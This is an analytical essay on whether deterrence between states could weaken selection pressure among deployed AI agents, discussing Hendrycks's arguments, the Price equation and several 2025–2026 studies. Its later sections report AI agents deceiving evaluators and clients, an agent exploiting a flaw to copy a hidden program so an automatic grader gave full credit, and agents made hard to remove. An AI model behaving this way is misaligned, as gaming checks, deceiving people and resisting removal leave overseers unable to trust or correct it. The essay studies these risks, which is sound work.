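# Can deterrence between states curb selection pressure among deployed AI agents?

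## The two arguments and the question between them

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect competition to create a selection pressure among AI agents, in which those that spread furthest may be those that gain influence at human expense. Some of the same writers propose deterrence between states as a remedy for a different danger, a race between great powers to build overwhelmingly capable AI. Great powers would hold each other's most ambitious AI projects in check by threatening to sabotage them. The question is whether this would also weaken the selection pressure that determines which agents companies, armies and governments use.

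Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in the United States, did much to popularise both ideas. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the danger of selection pressure among AI agents, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) presents deterrence between states as the remedy.

### Choosing an agent and stopping a project

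An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. A system that is told to repair a program, then reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question and stops is not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents in use at the end of 2025, covers only systems that can do most of a task independently but still rely on a person for critical decisions. In practice, these systems can choose their own tools and can change things on a computer as well as read them. Familiar examples are the programming agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the rise of such agents to 2025, when they became able to automate software tasks that take hours.

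A deployed agent is one that a company, a government or a private person has given real work and the access that work requires, as opposed to one that its developer is still training or testing. The distinction is less clear when a laboratory uses its own agents for AI research, because those agents are already doing real work although nobody outside the laboratory can buy them.

Deployment consists of many small choices. A firm looking for advertising help compares a few agents, adapts one to its needs, and drops it when another does better or costs less. Hendrycks uses a hypothetical case to show how such choices could add up. Users give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and limits, such as "don't break the law". Some less responsible firms loosen the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". The looser agent may seldom use its extra freedom, but it does better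 than the stricter one when it can benefit from breaking the law unnoticed. Other firms copy what works, so looser agents spread even though each firm chooses only its own agent and nobody decides that agents in general should be lawless.

A government deciding whether to start or halt a large AI project is in a different position, because it faces a single decision for which officials are answerable. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, suggested a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues, who discuss the proposal, picture the government using the Defense Production Act to channel AI chips to a desert compound that satellites would easily find. A foreign power could identify, watch and threaten that project. It is much harder to see what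 the same power could threaten to make thousands of firms stop preferring the agent that brings in more money.

### The argument from selection

Selection pressure is the tendency of people and organisations to copy, buy or imitate some variants more than others because of their traits. A variant's fitness is how much it spreads relative to its rivals. Selection can act on anything whose variants differ, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, so neither term requires genes or biological reproduction.

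Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that competition among companies and among militaries may weaken developers' safety measures, leaving selection as a dominant force in how AI develops. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not anything intends it. For example, when an AI system automates a task and leaves a person without a job, Hendrycks often counts that as selfish. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off. One careful developer cannot prevent this, because a less careful one will supply the agents that win. People choose each agent, but no one fully chooses which traits prevail among agents as a whole.

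Hendrycks wrote the paper alone and for a wide audience. In a note on its first page, he contrasts it with most of his other writing, which is for experimental AI researchers. The wider audience helps explain why he relies on examples such as lions, liver flukes and invented companies, and makes little use of measurement. He calls his main scenario speculative and far from certain. He is much more confident that some selection will occur, and treats its strength as the open question.

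His closing recommendations are to support AI safety research, to withhold rights from AIs for the next several decades, and to cooperate across borders on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". Sabotage is not on that list. Earlier in the paper, he cites arms-control treaties as evidence that hostile nations can agree to limit a technology.

### The argument from deterrence

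Deterrence is keeping someone from an act by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes it as shaping other parties' perception of risk to influence their behaviour. By that description, a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, but only on someone who can perceive the risk and change their behaviour.

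Hendrycks and two colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's race towards superintelligence whether or not the rival can control what it builds. The rival could use a superintelligence it controls to impose its will on everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone, itself included. The state will therefore threaten to disable the project, most likely by cyberattack, and a rival that expects sabotage has much less reason to make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an allusion to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja stress in their reply to critics, relies on pre-emption, with states disabling a threatening project before it succeeds.

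*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates a forecast and a recommendation that readers of this argument have sometimes confused. The forecast is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence on its own. The recommendation is to work toward a future in which the United States and China raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, with the threat still in place. The recommendation may matter more for selection, because it implies a long period in which AI keeps improving and companies have agents to choose between.

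The authorship and the audience had changed since 2023. Hendrycks now wrote with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. They wrote for national security policymakers. The Center for AI Safety recommended the longer "expert version" to policy professionals in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, and its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged policymakers in a statement to put the strategy into action. Deterrence is one of the strategy's three parts. The others are nonproliferation, meant to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, meant to strengthen a state's economy and military through AI.

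Hendrycks explained the strategy's timing in a March 2025 podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI systems were improving fast at tasks that take a lot of reasoning, and he wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when officials began to ask what to do. The gap between the United States and China had also narrowed, which he thought undercut the plan of simply racing ahead.

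### Who is in charge?

The two arguments seem to rest on different assumptions about people in office. In the argument from selection, those nominally in charge act for competitive forces. Hendrycks warns in his conclusion that, unless companies and nations cooperate, humanity will "act on the behalf of evolutionary forces". He makes no exception for governments, arguing that countries that resist automation fall behind just as companies do. In his wartime example, leaders expect a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they give their AI systems more autonomy, and certain defeat if they do not. He thinks rational leaders may take the risk. The argument from deterrence, however, depends on a government that can receive a threat, weigh it and call a project off.

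Hendrycks expressed both attitudes in the March 2025 interview. He told Frazier and colleagues that companies "do not have much ability to act otherwise", since competitive pressures largely determine their behaviour in advance, and that their safety work makes little difference. One thing he thought would matter was whether states deter each other from building superintelligence. He advised people who want to campaign on the subject to pressure their governments instead of the companies.

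This need not be a contradiction. If a government believes that the project would end in sabotage, the self-interest that drew it into the race becomes a reason to leave. On this reading, deterrence can work while governments remain competitive. That is a fair answer as far as motives go, and it may be the best case for treating states differently from firms.

Deterrence does less to give a government the ability to act. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that powerful corporations are already funding several efforts to build superintelligence. For domestic AI, they nonetheless recommend only light-touch legislation, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, and advise against nationalisation. A government under threat might therefore have to halt a project that it neither owns nor runs, at a company that, by Hendrycks's own account, can hardly stop itself. Even the power to do so would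 not change how a bank or a ministry chooses between two agents already on the market.

*Superintelligence Strategy* cites Hendrycks's 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, in its passage on erosion of control, which is the gradual loss of human control as competitors hand more decisions to AI, with no single decision to give control up. The citation supports the claim that those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind and must align with market pressures "rather than barter with them". The verb "barter" comes from the 2023 paper, where Hendrycks predicts defeat for companies and countries that "resist or barter with" the same trends. A second citation, in the appendix, supports a warning that natural selection would favour AIs over humans if states gave AIs rights.

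The erosion passage repeats the selection argument's claim that competition forces people to delegate. It leaves out the more distinctive half of that argument, about which agents win the resulting work and which traits help them win. When the three authors match each danger with a response, they also assign competitiveness, not deterrence, to erosion of control. This does not settle whether deterrence can curb selection, because a policy can have effects its designers did not intend. But anyone who expects deterrence to curb selection is claiming more for it than they did.

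### Three possible relations

The two arguments might conflict. States that cannot safely race for superintelligence may compete harder in other fields. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he expects competition to move into areas such as robotics, AI chips and drones. If some of that competition involved handing more work to agents, and doing so faster, deterrence would strengthen the dangerous pressure described in the argument from selection. The competitiveness part of the strategy would add to that pressure by encouraging rapid adoption of AI in the economy and the armed forces.

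The two arguments might instead complement each other. Hendrycks lists intense international competition among the conditions that strengthen selection, and *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to restrain one form of that competition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an essay on the case for cooperation, argues that mutual deterrence makes both sides slow down, whereas a race makes both speed up. Slower development could leave more time to notice harmful traits in agents before those traits spread. Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can lead states towards inspection and enforceable agreements, which is close to the cooperation Hendrycks called for in 2023.

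Deterrence and selection may instead operate at different stages and have little effect on each other. Deterrence would then govern whether anyone builds the most dangerous systems, while selection continued among the agents people already use. States could deter each other from any bid for dominance for decades while customers gradually replaced agents that have strict limits with agents that have loose ones. The two stages would overlap most in an intelligence recursion, Hendrycks and colleagues' term for fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. Variants could compete and replace one another before any customer chose between them, and this would happen within the kind of project that deterrence is meant to stop.

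## How selection acts on AI agents in use

Selection can act on AI agents without anyone intending them to evolve. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions that together are enough for selection: a population contains different variants (variation), later members resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three.

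### Variation, retention and differential fitness

Two firms can license the same model and still run different agents, because each firm chooses its own instructions, tools and permissions. One firm may let its agent spend money without approval while the other requires a signature. Hendrycks expects this variety to last because users have different needs. A private person wants an assistant that fits their habits, an army wants agents for defence, and a company wants profit. He also thinks a gradual spread of many useful agents is more realistic than a single system leaping from incompetence to near-omnipotence.

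Retention is easy for software because a user can copy an agent exactly, but it does not require exact copies. A developer who trains a new model from scratch usually reuses the architecture, data and training environments that worked before, and a firm can imitate a rival's set-up after seeing its results. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome attracted users with features such as tabbed browsing and extensions. Microsoft later replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which is built on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread through a competitor's product.

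Agents differ in fitness whenever customers renew one and drop another. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give two everyday examples in *Alignment by Socialization*. Customers return to the copy of an agent that finished their previous job, and platforms block copies that break their rules. Price, speed and accuracy affect such decisions, and traits that no customer asked for may also affect them.

Hendrycks adds a condition from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, that the trait must itself help cause the difference in spread. Suppose the cheapest agents on the market also happened to have the loosest limits. Loose limits would spread along with low prices, but buyers would be selecting for price, and a strict agent at the same price would sell just as well.

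Many things meet Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks lists musical genres, languages, political parties and car designs among them. He sets AI agents apart because they can act for themselves, might one day persist without people, and compete with people directly. Meeting the conditions implies that the mix of agents in use will shift, but not in which direction.

### The Price equation and a worked example

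The geneticist George Price published a general equation for such shifts in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Applied to deployed agents, the symbols have these meanings:

- z is the trait of one deployment, written as a number. Here z is 1 if the user has told the agent only not to get caught breaking the law, and 0 if the user has told it never to break the law.
- w is the fitness of one deployment: the number of successors it leaves in the next round through renewal, copying or imitation.
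- z̄ and w̄ are the averages of z and w over all current deployments. With the trait coded as 0 or 1, z̄ is simply the share of loose agents.
- Δz̄ is the change in that share from one round to the next.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when deployments with the trait leave more successors than those without it.
- Δz is the average trait of a deployment's successors minus the deployment's own trait. It is zero when copies are faithful.
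- E is the average over all current deployments, so E(wΔz) counts a change more heavily when the deployment leaves more successors.

The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures how the trait changes in transmission, for example when a firm copies a loosely constrained agent and then tightens its instructions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the equation in a few lines from the definitions of fitness and average. The equation holds whatever makes people copy one agent more than another, so it cannot be used to predict anything until someone supplies the fitness values.

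Take 100 deployments, with purely illustrative numbers. Eighty use strict agents and 20 use loose ones. In each round a strict deployment leaves 1.0 successors on average and a loose one 1.2, and all copies are faithful. The calculation for the first round is:

- z̄ = 20/100 = 0.20
- w̄ = 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.2 = 1.04
- the average of w times z = 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24
- Cov(w, z) = 0.24 − 1.04 × 0.20 = 0.032
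- E(wΔz) = 0, because copies are faithful
- Δz̄ = 0.032/1.04 ≈ 0.031

The loose share rises from 20% to 23.1% in the next round, which has 80 strict and 24 loose deployments. The ratio of loose to strict agents starts at one to four and grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. The table also shows the case where loose agents leave only 1.05 successors each.

| Round | Loose share at 1.2 successors | Loose share at 1.05 successors |
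|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 38% | 24% |
| 10 | 61% | 29% |
| 20 | 91% | 40% |

In this example, strict agents never lose a customer. There are still 80 strict deployments after twenty rounds, but the loose ones have grown from 20 to about 767. A supplier of strict agents could see steady sales and think nothing was wrong.

A trait with an advantage in copying may still not take over, because transmission can slow or reverse its spread. Suppose one in ten firms that copy a loose agent make its instructions strict. The loose share after one round is then 20.8% instead of 23.1%, and it eventually levels off at 40%. If at least one in six firms do so, loose agents gradually disappear, even though they still leave more successors than strict ones.

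### Why the successful traits might be selfish

The figure of 1.2 is based on Hendrycks's expectation that loose limits help an agent spread by leaving it more options. He also expects several other traits to help agents spread.

Selection can favor certain traits in AI agents even if the agents don't want to survive. One is appearing useful. People reward an AI system for statements they believe are true, so when they are mistaken, they reward it for agreeing with them. Another is being hard to remove. If two agents are equally good, a firm can easily drop the one that is separate from its daily operations, but may keep the one its billing and staffing depend on because switching would cost too much. Access to resources and influence also helps an agent achieve its user's goals, and that success leads to wider adoption.

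Evolution has also produced cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether it might lead AI systems to cooperate with people. Animals and people often help those who can help them in return, but he expects people to have little to offer AI systems far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their kin, but AI systems are more similar to one another than to people. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems gains from including people only if the people contribute something. He grants that more intelligent systems might discover moral truths, but this would protect people only if such truths exist, favour human beings and govern what the systems do.

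These arguments are strongest for AI systems that no longer need people. Deployed agents still depend on people for computing power, access and customers, so reciprocity is more likely to work now than in the distant case that concerns Hendrycks most.

The word "selfish" is also ambiguous. In evolutionary theory, behaviour is altruistic if it helps others reproduce at a cost to one's own reproduction. In everyday speech, altruism depends on motive. A mother who loves her child is altruistic in her motives but selfish in the evolutionary sense, because her care spreads her own genes. A fertility doctor who works only for money and never finds time to have children is selfish in motive but altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

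An AI agent can likewise be "selfish" in the technical sense and still care about people. If people prefer to copy agents that care about their welfare, then caring spreads an agent's information, and that makes a caring agent technically selfish. Hendrycks therefore infers too quickly from technical selfishness that the most influential agents will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". An agent that only pretended to care might spread just as well, or better if it could exploit its users unnoticed. Whether real or feigned concern spreads further therefore depends on how well people can tell them apart.

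Hendrycks weakens the link between selfishness and power-seeking by noting in the appendix that an agent that hoards resources may spread less than one that gives some up to create successors. He also counts an AI system as selfish if it makes a company dependent on it, even if the system has no concept of human beings. This broad definition makes it easier to defend the claim that selection favours selfish agents, but we can infer less from that claim about how dangerous those agents would be.

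### Three sources of intensity

Hendrycks says three things make selection intense: fast adaptation, many varied AIs, and strong economic or international competition. He argues that anyone who thinks selection is negligible has to show that adaptation will be slow and that there will be few different agents and little competition. Each of the three affects a different part of the worked example.

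Faster adaptation shortens each round of selection. If firms reconsider their agents once a year, the loose share takes twenty years to reach 91%. If they do so every month, it takes twenty months. Hendrycks imagines AI systems that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and some research already points that way. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists systems such as AlphaEvolve, which uses AI to generate, test and keep improved solutions, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which extends this cycle to AI agents themselves. Selection can still be slower than modification. If an agent's code changes every hour but its customers compare products only once a quarter, selection by customers happens quarterly.

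Selection changes a population faster when its members vary more. In a population with two types, the covariance equals the difference in fitness multiplied by the two shares, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. If only 1% of agents are loose, the same advantage adds about 0.2 percentage points to their share in a round. If half are loose, it adds about 4.5, and if every deployment uses the same kind of agent, it adds nothing. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation in fitness. Harris proves a version of it and shows that it is certain to hold only when offspring do not differ from their parents, a condition that AI systems designing their own successors would not meet.

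Competition widens the gap in fitness between variants. A firm with a secure market can keep a second-best agent for years at little cost, but one that expects its rivals to undercut it may have to switch at once. An army that fears defeat may feel the same pressure. In the table, loose agents reach 91% after twenty rounds with a 20% advantage, but only 40% with a 5% advantage.

To weaken selection among deployed agents, a policy would have to lengthen the rounds of selection, reduce the number or variety of agents, or reduce the disadvantage of using a less competitive agent.

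### Breeding or wild evolution?

The fullest philosophical reply to Hendrycks is Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian and tends to produce selfishness only when it is blind. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully traits are passed on, how smoothly fitness changes with small changes in traits, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria with heritable mutations are close to the standard case. Growing empires are a marginal case because they have no clear offspring, though some do better than others.

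Boudry and Friederich find AI systems far from the standard case of natural selection in several respects. Engineers make large changes on purpose and sometimes replace a whole design, whereas organisms usually change through small random mutations. AI developers borrow from competitors, so lines of descent mix more than they do in most organisms, which inherit from one or two parents. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to a third difference, that people with some foresight decide which systems to build, release and retire.

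The first two differences barely weaken Hendrycks's argument. The Price equation applies to any successor that resembles its predecessor, and a trait copied from a competitor spreads as surely as an inherited one. Deliberate design may even speed up evolution. In its account of a 2026 paper on AI that can evolve, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says such systems could pass on improvements acquired during use and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations.

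Foresight is a more serious matter, which Boudry and Friederich illustrate with domestication. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have selected many breeds for meekness and obedience. A dog that attacks people is likely to be put down or kept from breeding. Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions but has mostly produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a minimal meaning of "natural selection", which covers dog breeding, to show that selection will occur, then switching to a narrower one, blind selection, to predict what it will produce.

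Boudry and Friederich do not think that domestication guarantees safety. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also consider whether competition might defeat the breeder's intentions, and point to aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that have become safer over the decades. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects safety may go out of business. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses than an aircraft and that its inner workings are harder to understand. They think this makes regulation harder but gives no reason to expect selfishness in particular.

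Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the results could be as bad as he fears if advanced AI systems went feral, by which they mean that the systems copied themselves and competed for resources without human supervision. Boudry (2025) reports in *The Selfish Machine* that the two had disagreed about AI risk but moved closer while writing, and that Friederich now worries less about selection and Boudry worries more. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

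In today's market for AI agents, people control almost every act of copying, as breeders do. But there are thousands of these people, they want different things, and none controls the whole population, so the market fits neither description well.

### What formal models show about breeders

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different complaint in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He observed that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, yet Hendrycks reached an alarming conclusion without one. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. It would also let people use contracts that reward good work, as an employer does with staff whose effort is hard to observe. He added that few people want a ruthless research assistant, so the main question is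 how much ruthlessness users would choose in their agents.

Several models published in 2026 take up parts of that challenge, and they support neither side completely.

Harris's model most strongly challenges the idea that control over reproduction is enough. In the model, AI systems design their own successors, but people control fitness completely because they decide how much computing power each system receives. Harris supposes that part of a system's fitness comes from genuine capability and the rest from deceiving its evaluators, and that the two parts add together. He also assumes that the two evolve independently, that fitness has an upper limit, and that every system has at least a small fixed chance of leaving a permanent, unchanging line of copies. Under these assumptions, both capability and deception rise towards the highest levels the population can reach.

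Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. In Harris's model, however, deception can start without a selfish motive, and it spreads because people copy whatever looks good to them. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that a human breeder can act only on "external and visible characters". This makes it much harder to select for honesty in an agent than for a visible trait such as a spaniel's ears.

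Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling human judges, though agents might still exploit loopholes in the tests. Brennan and colleagues show that such tests can also favor agents that break rules. In their model, an agent must sometimes choose between completing a task and keeping a rule, and only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. When an automated scorer checks only whether the task is done, agents that always put the task first multiply fastest.

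Outside such a test, the result can reverse. Brennan and colleagues consider an environment that rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, applying the same criterion to every copy in a generation. A family of agents that always puts the task first dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded, on average after five generations. In the fastest-growing family, 80% of copies put the task first and 20% put good conduct first. Each copy succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 80% for one that always does the task, but the family survives whichever is rewarded.

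This protection requires one verdict that applies to all copies. If each customer judges only its own agent, the risks average out and always doing the task is best. If the verdict is common half the time, the best share for the task is 88%. The ordinary market for agents seems closer to separate verdicts, where one firm's bad experience leaves the others' contracts untouched. A scandal that led every customer to drop the same model would be closer to a common verdict.

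*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes nearest to Cowen's picture of people rewarding AI systems that benefit them. In its model, some systems use resources to help people, while others use everything to replicate themselves. The helpful systems gain an advantage when people direct aid specifically at them, especially after a failure that hits many copies at once, such as a fault in shared infrastructure. If people restore the helpful systems first, helpfulness acts as a kind of insurance against such failures. Making humanity richer in general doesn't give the helpful systems an advantage, because their rivals share the benefit.

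Lo and Zhao give Cowen's optimism a firm basis, but they also show its limits. The insurance fails if people cannot tell which systems helped them, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. People may also stop making the effort to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, since everyone benefits from that work, including those who don't do it. Stronger penalties won't necessarily help, because when evaluation is imperfect they can favour systems that evade control or only appear to comply.

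### Human choice under competition

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding in his appendix, where he wrote that the people nominally in charge of AI usually choose what keeps them competitive rather than what they would want without rivals. He sees little point in calling a firm's choice of agent artificial selection if the firm made it to avoid losing business. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He adds that once a firm's operations depend on an agent, it may be too late to remove it.

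This argument refutes the claim that human choice rules out selection, because the fitness values in the Price equation can come from procurement officers as well as from predators. It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with dogs. A breeder who dislikes aggression can avoid breeding aggressive dogs, but a firm that would prefer every company to use strict agents may still choose a loose one if it expects its rivals to do so. The firms' shared preference then has no effect on which agents are selected.

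But the reply does not show that selection will favour selfish or dangerous traits. If natural selection includes every choice that firms make under competition, lions and cuckoos are poor guides to its results, because no buyer chose which of those animals would reproduce. Airlines also choose aircraft under fierce competition, and aircraft have become safer. Boudry and Friederich are right on this point, and Hendrycks needs a separate argument about what buyers reward.

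A safe aircraft and a loosely constrained AI agent differ mostly in who suffers when something goes wrong and whether anyone notices. Passengers bear the risk of a crash themselves, and a crash is public. If a firm's advertising agent quietly breaks the law, the firm keeps the profit while competitors or consumers bear the loss, possibly without ever finding out. Boudry plausibly argues that neither customers nor hostile states want AI that turns against its makers. But the agent in Hendrycks's example serves its user at other people's expense, and a user may be content with that.

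Hendrycks's case is therefore strongest for traits that profit the buyer but harm others, and for traits that buyers cannot detect. It is weakest for visible faults that harm the buyer, such as deleting the firm's own files. His three sources of intensity affect how fast selection works, not which traits it favours, so they apply to both kinds of trait. Easing competition would slow the spread of loose agents where breaking the law is profitable, but also of reliable agents where customers reward reliability.

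## Evidence of selection among AI agents so far

Hendrycks's argument depends on whether the AI systems that win customers and further use are in practice the ones that mislead people or break rules. Theory cannot settle this. Most of the evidence comes from simulations with language models, the systems behind today's agents, and some comes from agents that misbehaved during tests inside AI companies. Customers, developers and the agents themselves can all affect which traits spread.

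### Customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and measured how the training affected the models' honesty. They used Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta. Both are small open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

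For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the majority's choice, including the reasoning it had written beforehand. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of the messages. The trained model then competed with its untrained original on new items, and a further language model checked the messages for false claims. Text feedback gave these results:

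| Model and task | Trained model's win rate | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% of messages | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen on social media, but fewer than one in twenty posts were false even after the increase. The 6.3% gain in sales and 14% rise in deceptive marketing that appear together in the paper's abstract come from different training methods.

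El and Zou find that success and harmful behaviour rose together in eight of ten comparisons, but false claims did not always track success. Under the simpler training, Qwen's pitches beat the original model's by less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet the share with false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their false claims became rarer. Some of the false claims may therefore be a by-product of training a model to sound persuasive, rather than what persuaded the audience. The persuasive skill carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

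The audience in this experiment selected messages, not agents. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats training within a single model as development and uses "selection" only for whole trained models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, deploy or abandon. On that view, El and Zou show which way an audience pushes a model. Selection among models would begin when developers kept the versions that sold best and dropped the others.

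The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November 2026 on a claim by the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs consider the trend a security risk. If they are right about the reasons, customers are selecting models on a large scale, but for traits that are harmless in themselves. The danger would come from other traits that spread along with these. A firm that can alter a model can also loosen its limits, and the Center for AI Safety notes in its newsletter that open models often come without the safety testing that closed ones receive.

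### What developers reject and what they reward

A developer can stop a model before any customer can choose it. The Center for AI Safety reports that in August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of a model called Astra because it might be the first to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI also paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security standards. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

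These decisions suggest that competition still leaves developers some choice. OpenAI accepted delays in a fiercely competitive market, much as Boudry and Friederich's dog breeder refuses to breed from an aggressive animal. But one company's decisions do not bind its rivals, and developers can remove only the faults that their tests detect.

During training, OpenAI had rewarded behaviour it did not want. Its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company in July 2026, gives an example. An agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, reached the hidden program and copied it. The automatic grader gave the copy full credit, so training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI blocked most of the tricks it noticed, but cheating still became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. As in Harris's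 model, the reward went to what looked good, but here an automatic grader made that judgement instead of a person.

### Simulated markets

A simulation published in October 2026 comes closest to selection as Lewontin defined it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. In each round, every agent answered an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency. In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they were not fined for mistakes but paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced.

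Agents started with 1,000 units and left the market when their balance fell below zero. To replace each agent that left, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had a language model vary its instructions to create a new agent. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the market's payment rules, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so none of them could plan to exploit those rules.

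Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection. In it, two random agents left in every round, and random members of the population supplied the instructions for their replacements. The averages over ten runs of each version were:

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
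| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, even though the market put no price on it. Agents that wrote out their working made fewer mistakes but used more tokens, so a charge on tokens removed them. By the end, typical instructions told the agent to be "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Weak safeguards could spread among agents in the same way if safeguards cost money and nobody checks for them.

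The version without selection isolates the transmission term of the Price equation, which here is the effect of rewriting alone. Rewriting seems to have made the agents more careful, although the change was not statistically significant with only ten runs. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore have come from rewriting. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because it went against the apparent effect of rewriting.

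Selection in these markets was also far harsher than in most real ones. Based on first-round figures, an average agent in either market would have lost more than 200 units a round and gone bankrupt in its fifth round. No customer read the answers, either. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that inaccurate agents would do worse where someone verifies the work, but point out that in some fields nobody does or can do so.

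*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates selection by users. Each of 512 users picks a model and a general attitude for it to follow, and less successful users copy more successful ones. With moderate selection and occasional random changes, the population kept fluctuating around a favoured combination and never settled on a single one, so a trait with an advantage need not take over a whole market.

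Agents can also change their own behaviour under competition. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had information about its own true abilities, but the client, another language model, had only the bidders' statements. After one session, an agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. When nobody had told the agents whether they could deceive, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns with deceptive content from 64% to 78%. Both measures rose for all six models tested.

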